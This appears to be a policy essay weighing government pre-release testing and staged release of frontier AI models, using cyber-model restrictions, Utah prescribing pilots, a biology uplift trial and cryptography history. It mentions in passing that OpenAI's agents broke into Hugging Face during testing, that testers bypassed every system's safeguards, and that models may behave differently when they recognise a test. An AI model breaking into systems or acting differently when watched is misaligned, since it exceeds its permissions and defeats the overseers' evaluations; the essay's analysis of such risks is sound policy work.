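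The British institute isn't legally independent either. It belongs to the science ministry, and ministers can change its remit. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work. On the same day the government announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The ministry both promotes AI and examines it, the combination that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission. The institute is protected by its budget and by its habit of publishing, even about its own accident, because a minister's break with that habit to suppress a finding would be noticeable.

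### Why an imperfect test can still help

Government testing can still help despite these weaknesses. Suppose 5 in every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Passed by the test | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

About 1.2% of the models that pass are dangerous, compared with 5% of all models tested. But about 70% of the flagged models are actually safe, so a flag is a good reason to examine a model further or release it in stages, but not to ban it outright. A pass shouldn't count as a guarantee of safety, though companies would be tempted to advertise it as one.

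Governments also learn things from testing that they can use elsewhere. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments can't regulate AI effectively until they understand it better. UK AISI pointed out in 2024 that state testers can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack. A cyber defence agency can learn from a test what kind of attack to prepare for, even if the test never blocks a model.

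The public benefits less if it never sees the test results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they choose. That overlooks the government testers, but those tests are roughly all an American outsider can check for most new models.

### From a finding to a decision

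The temporary restriction on Fable 5 in June 2026 is the clearest case of officials acting on a reported danger. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* (Sy and Hudgins) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted White House officials that Friday to warn them about Fable 5's safeguards. The administration almost immediately imposed export restrictions. These barred foreign nationals from using the models, according to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026), and Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting out everyone.

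The government acted quickly, but it may have judged badly. Many security experts who saw the evidence said other models could do the same things and the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers complained in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. Two weeks after the restriction, Lutnick let some companies and agencies use Mythos again, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann (2026), in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

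The government published no measurement that outsiders could use to check either decision. The testing centre was well placed to compare Fable 5 with rival models, which would have shown whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify.

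Officials acted without an agreed test to follow, while the testers had no power to act on what they found. To connect testing to action, the government could decide in advance which test results require a response, and name an official who must respond within a fixed time and can delay the release until then. The testers would also need access to models that developers are using internally, and the right to send their findings to Congress without White House approval. They could keep technical details classified and still publish whether a model's results required a response. Developers would need a way to appeal, since most of an imperfect test's warnings may be false alarms.

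### Counting what the tests catch

The most useful measure would compare the number of serious dangers that government testers find before release with the number that anyone finds afterwards. For each danger, the record should include who found it, how long it took and what the developer changed. The few public cases look bad for the government testers. The US centre found the ChatGPT Agent flaws after release, and a company gave the warning about Fable 5 three days after release. But these cases are a biased sample, because governments and developers keep most pre-release findings confidential.

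Testers could also re-examine each model six months later with more computing power and better tools. If the later scores were usually much higher, the first tests would have been too weak. Testers could also give models the same tasks in an obvious test and in a convincing copy of ordinary work, to see how much recognizing a test changes a model's results.

Two national testers can compare their findings to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose the US centre finds 12 serious flaws in a model and UK AISI, working separately, finds 10, with 6 found by both. UK AISI has found half of the US centre's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together they have found 16, leaving about four undiscovered. If they use similar methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the true total will be higher than this estimate.

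Licensing would look much more workable if such figures showed that testers catch most serious dangers before release without too many false alarms. If most are still found only after release, governments would do better to spend the money on monitoring models in use and being able to withdraw them quickly.

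## What holding a technology back costs, and what misuse it prevents

Even if government testers catch every dangerous model, someone has to decide whether to hold it back, and delay can also do harm. While a model that is good at finding security flaws is withheld, hospitals and power companies keep running software with flaws it could have found. Tighter control is worthwhile only if the misuse it prevents would do more harm than the delay.

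Supporters of licensing or state control mostly think that misuse could be catastrophic and that the public can wait a few months for a better model. Supporters of voluntary cooperation more often think that waiting sacrifices large benefits and that determined attackers will soon get a similar model elsewhere. In the invented release example, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, staged release gives up 40 in benefit and avoids 180 in expected harm. Both figures are assumptions, but events in 2026 produced some evidence about them.

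### Restricting a model or restricting its users

Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic kept a model from the public, while OpenAI released its model but limited what most people could do with it.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, including its launch partners Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to TechInformed, they could use the model for defensive work such as scanning code and testing their own systems' resistance to attack, and Anthropic had no plan to make it generally available. Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* adds that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. One flaw the model found was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, free software that many programs use to play video. Automated tools had run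 the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the bug.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Those requirements matter because every new organisation adds another place where access can leak. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor.

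OpenAI sorts users by how much they have proved about themselves. It announced the most permissive version on 7 May in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The table follows OpenAI's three levels.

| Version | Safeguards | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | General work by anyone |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Adjusted for approved defensive work | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking that patches work |
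| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Most permissive, with stronger identity checks and account controls | Authorised attacks on systems, to test their defences |

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for code that demonstrates a published flaw in a popular web toolkit. Defenders use such code to check that a patch works, and criminals could use it to break in. The ordinary version flagged the request as a possible risk and told the user how to apply for trusted access.

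OpenAI's method loses less of the benefit. A chemist or a teacher can use the new model in full, and only security workers who can't pass the vetting go without. Neowin reports that OpenAI had opened an earlier security model to thousands of developers in April, while Anthropic's went to a select few. But OpenAI's method depends on its filters, and British government testers have got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Keeping a model from the public avoids the risk that members of the public will bypass its filters.

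Anthropic's head start was short. A month after its announcement, The Decoder judged GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly equal to Mythos on tests of cyberattack skill. Anthropic had expected such abilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". In September OpenAI again split a release by ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber risk, and that it would release the model broadly but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

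Defenders have fixed many software flaws since April. Richard Horne, head of Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, said in November that the makers of Linux had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month and that big technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, Martin reported. Horne credited AI in general, so the figures don't show how much early access to the restricted models contributed. They also leave out the flaws that excluded organisations would have found with access.

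### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying a slower kind of staged release in medicine. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that an AI app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments to adults there since October 2026, starting at $4.99 a month. The app can choose only from a fixed list of skin treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

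ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a three-stage pilot of an AI app that prescribes medication. In the first stage, a doctor approves every prescription for 100 patients before it goes out. The app then prescribes on its own to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews its decisions every day. After that, doctors review only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

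These stages would reveal a common mistake but could easily miss a rare one. If the app makes a dangerous error with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing such an error is about 10% among the first 100 patients and about 40% among the 500 in the second stage. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in earlier real cases. If they disagree with 4% in the second stage, the app will have issued prescriptions to 20 patients before a doctor finds the problem. That is probably tolerable for a mild skin cream.

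The stakes are higher in an older Utah pilot. The company Doctronic charges $4 to renew any of about 190 medicines, including drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day because a doctor was still checking every renewal and the state could cancel the pilot at any time (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported so far posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients.

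The benefit so far is also modest. Patients made 2,317 requests to Doctronic from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no harm to patients, but those are its own figures. The program's legal status is also uncertain, because Utah waived its own rules but can't waive federal law. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)).

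A developer would learn less from using Utah's method on a frontier model. The first 100 acne patients are much like the next thousand, so their results help predict later results. But Anthropic's partners are very different from the criminals who might use Mythos after a wider release, so a few months of good behaviour by Apple and JPMorganChase is almost no evidence about misuse. Early access does give defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tool, so the developer should widen access according to how much defenders have fixed.

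### The models behind the autumn attacks

In late August, technology companies predicted in a letter that AI-assisted attacks would become more numerous and more complicated (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The number of attacks soon grew, but those the NCSC described in November were fast and persistent, not especially sophisticated.

The attackers used software that lets an AI agent search a target for weaknesses, try each one and learn from its failures. According to Martin, the NCSC said a program called Artex was receiving the most attention. Artex was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks interrupted services, while others gave intruders access to a network for later use.

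This software needs a model to operate it. The NCSC said attackers used cheap, capable open models or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Anthropic and OpenAI can't keep criminals away from open models, but they can act against resellers by checking who their customers are and closing accounts that seem to serve many hidden users. For this kind of crime, identity checks may prevent more harm than withholding the newest model from everyone.

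The agency added that basic security measures would have prevented nearly everything it saw, and that the attacks are, for now, noisy and easy to detect. Restrictions on frontier models evidently didn't prevent the autumn rise, but we can't tell from the rise how much worse things would have been if criminals had been able to use Mythos since April. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences can't yet be relied on. If Chismon is right, releasing a stronger model early would have been harmful.

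### A biology trial with 153 beginners

One worry about biological weapons is that AI could let someone without training do laboratory work that normally takes years to learn. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly dividing 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

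Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

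Because the filters were off, the trial also suggests that they could probably have prevented little misuse by beginners like these in mid-2025. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. They often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that the researchers say newer specialised systems make far less often. The trial also left out trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and might gain more from a good one. But the organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI, so a government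 can't rely on it to justify relaxing safeguards on the models of late 2026.

### Twenty-five years of restrictions on cryptography

The US government spent about 25 years trying to hold cryptography back. The same code that protects a bank transfer can hide a spy's messages.

Until the 1970s, intelligence agencies did most of the serious research on encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1977 three MIT researchers devised RSA, which later protected much of internet commerce. That July an NSA employee warned a professional association in a letter that publishing such work might break the law on arms exports, which covered encryption. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper while its lawyers reviewed the matter, then resumed. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two inventors'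 patent applications. One of them, the Wisconsin professor George Davida, risked prison if he discussed his invention. Officials lifted both orders within months, after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then turned to cooperation. Under a voluntary scheme that a panel of academics and officials recommended in 1981, researchers could send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the researchers could refuse. By most accounts it seldom objected. In 1989, however, it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on two new encryption methods, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. That didn't stop a reviewer from leaking the paper. An activist put it on the internet, and the methods appeared at a conference the following year.

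Export limits on encryption lasted longer. In the 1990s American companies could easily sell encryption software abroad only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found one in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold stronger products, and Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP had spread around the world since 1991. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges. In January 2000 the government let companies export ordinary retail products with keys of any length after a single review.

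The restrictions had benefits. Intelligence agencies could read weakly protected foreign messages for longer, though how much they learned is secret. Secrecy also helped defenders at least once. When IBM designed the government's standard cipher in the mid-1970s, its researchers knew of a powerful attack that academics didn't discover and publish until about 1990. IBM protected the public by strengthening the cipher against this attack and, at the NSA's request, kept the reason secret. But the NSA also persuaded IBM to shorten the cipher's key, and by 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 could break it in under three days.

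Limits on exporting encryption hurt exporters and their customers. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the limits would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. That estimate depends heavily on guesses about lost sales. A 1996 report by a National Research Council committee is better evidence. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had clearance to see secret material, and the committee still concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Some of the damage lasted after the limits ended. In 2015 researchers found that about a third of secure websites would still accept the weak keys of the 1990s, so an attacker could trick a browser into using one.

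Holding back a discovery also works only until somebody else makes it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the essence of RSA in 1973. The agency kept this secret until 1997, but MIT's researchers published their version in 1977, so secrecy delayed public access to the method by about four years. A frontier model is easier to contain than a mathematical idea, because training one takes a huge number of chips. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, recalling them is no easier than recalling the RSA paper.

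### The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on encryption that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. The first badly weakened HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and the second worked against a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither threatened a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing was ideal. The world is moving to encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and designers can still drop a weak candidate before anyone depends on it.

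In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed flaws in cryptography that people depend on. The companies had already told the government about the flaws, and they withheld the methods from the public. In 1977, by contrast, the NSA tried to restrain researchers who wanted to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that looking for weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

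Secrecy also made the threat hard to judge. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but in its own notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings "rattled markets". Bitcoin owners, for example, couldn't tell whether the flaws affected the mathematics that protects their money. Similarly, an organisation with old equipment doesn't know what to replace first.

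The NSA also has a conflict of interest in keeping this secret, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It could use the flaws against other countries until they upgrade. The companies made that less likely by supporting a public call for everyone to move to the new standards.

Keeping the flaws secret protects people better the faster they upgrade their systems. If attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding the same flaws, they have a 30% chance of finding them within seven months, about the time the two companies have given themselves. For a hospital that needs three years to upgrade, the chance is 84%. The 5% figure may be too low, since two companies found the flaws separately in the same few months.

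### Two errors in drug approval

Drug regulators have the best data on the two mistakes any gatekeeper can make: approving something harmful and delaying something useful. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. In countries that allowed it, the drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work.

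The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half since a 1962 law required proof that drugs work. Some useful medicines arrived years later than in Britain. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one heart drug, practolol, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. In 1981 the FDA approved a related drug, timolol, which had a similar benefit for heart patients without that danger. The delay therefore led to many deaths, but it also spared some Americans from a harmful drug.

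In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The law hadn't lowered the standard of evidence, so most of the gain came from shortening the queue. A government that gives its AI testers too little money could lengthen the queue without raising the standard. But reviews can also be too fast. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that same year that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times.

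The right balance also depends on what happens to people while they wait. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, regulators should accept roughly a one-in-four chance that a useless drug passes its trial. The usual limit is 2.5%, which they found too lax for some milder diseases. By the same reasoning, a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe deserves a stricter standard than one that makes ordinary fraud easier. Drug regulators can estimate the harm from approving a bad drug and from rejecting a good one because there are many patients and each bad drug harms a limited number of them, but nobody can count AI catastrophes in the same way.

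### Models that never leave the company

A withheld model can still do good or harm, because its developer often keeps using it. The release example counts both as zero, which is right only if nobody runs the model. Researchers found the cryptographic flaws with unreleased models, so the ability to weaken the internet's security existed inside two companies before the public knew of it. A thief or a disloyal employee could have misused it. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face during testing, when no customer had access to them.

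Suppose internal use gives society 5% of the benefit and leaves 10% of the expected harm. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, that is a benefit of 5 and an expected harm of 20, for a net value of −15, compared with 40 for staged release and 0 for switching the model off. Internal use is better than switching the model off only if it leaves less than 2.5% of the expected harm.

When a company keeps a model internal, the public loses access to a better tutor or programmer, and outside researchers can't study how the model fails. Outsiders can still benefit, as when Anthropic and OpenAI warned the government about the encryption flaws, but only from what the company chooses to look for and pass on. The case for keeping a model internal is strongest when the company uses the time to fix a particular danger and limits the model's work until then. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security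 around their most capable models, which would reduce the risk of theft but not the risk from their own staff or agents.

### Measured numbers and guesses

Much of the release example still rests on guesswork.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of full release | 100 | Counts of flaws found and fixed, with no total for other uses |
| Benefit that staged release keeps | 60% | Results from organisations with access, but none for those without |
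| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | Expert judgement |
| Harm from a catastrophe | 20,000 | Scenarios |
| Expected harm that remains under staged release | 10% | Almost none |

The last figure depends heavily on what attackers can get elsewhere. Suppose the expected harm under full release is still 200, but part of it would happen whatever this developer did, because attackers would use another developer's model. Staged release can then prevent only 90% of the remaining harm.

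| Harm that would happen anyway | Full release | Staged release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | −100 | −50 | −100 |
| 90% | −100 | −122 | −180 |

Staged release is the best choice until about 78% of the harm would happen anyway. Beyond that, full release does the least damage, because holding back deprives the public of benefits and barely slows attackers. The best choice therefore depends on the kind of misuse. For the ordinary break-ins of autumn 2026, the share of harm that would happen anyway may well be that high, since attackers managed with open models and old flaws. For an attack that needs the best model, the share could be close to zero until an open model can match it.

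Investigators could narrow the range by recording which model attackers used in each serious incident and how they got it. Developers could compare those records with how long open models take to match each dangerous ability. If most serious attacks used open models that had caught up within three months, a six-month restriction would be hard to defend.

The next time Anthropic widens access, it could measure the benefits. If more organisations qualified than it could serve at once, it could draw lots to decide who went first. After three months, it would compare the organisations with access to those still waiting, counting the serious flaws each group had fixed and the break-ins each had suffered. The same counts would show whether small hospitals and utilities have enough staff to use such a model at all.

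For biology, researchers could repeat the 2025 trial with current models and roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as before. They would need that many to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate. They should also include some trained biologists, and they would need to repeat the trial as models improve.
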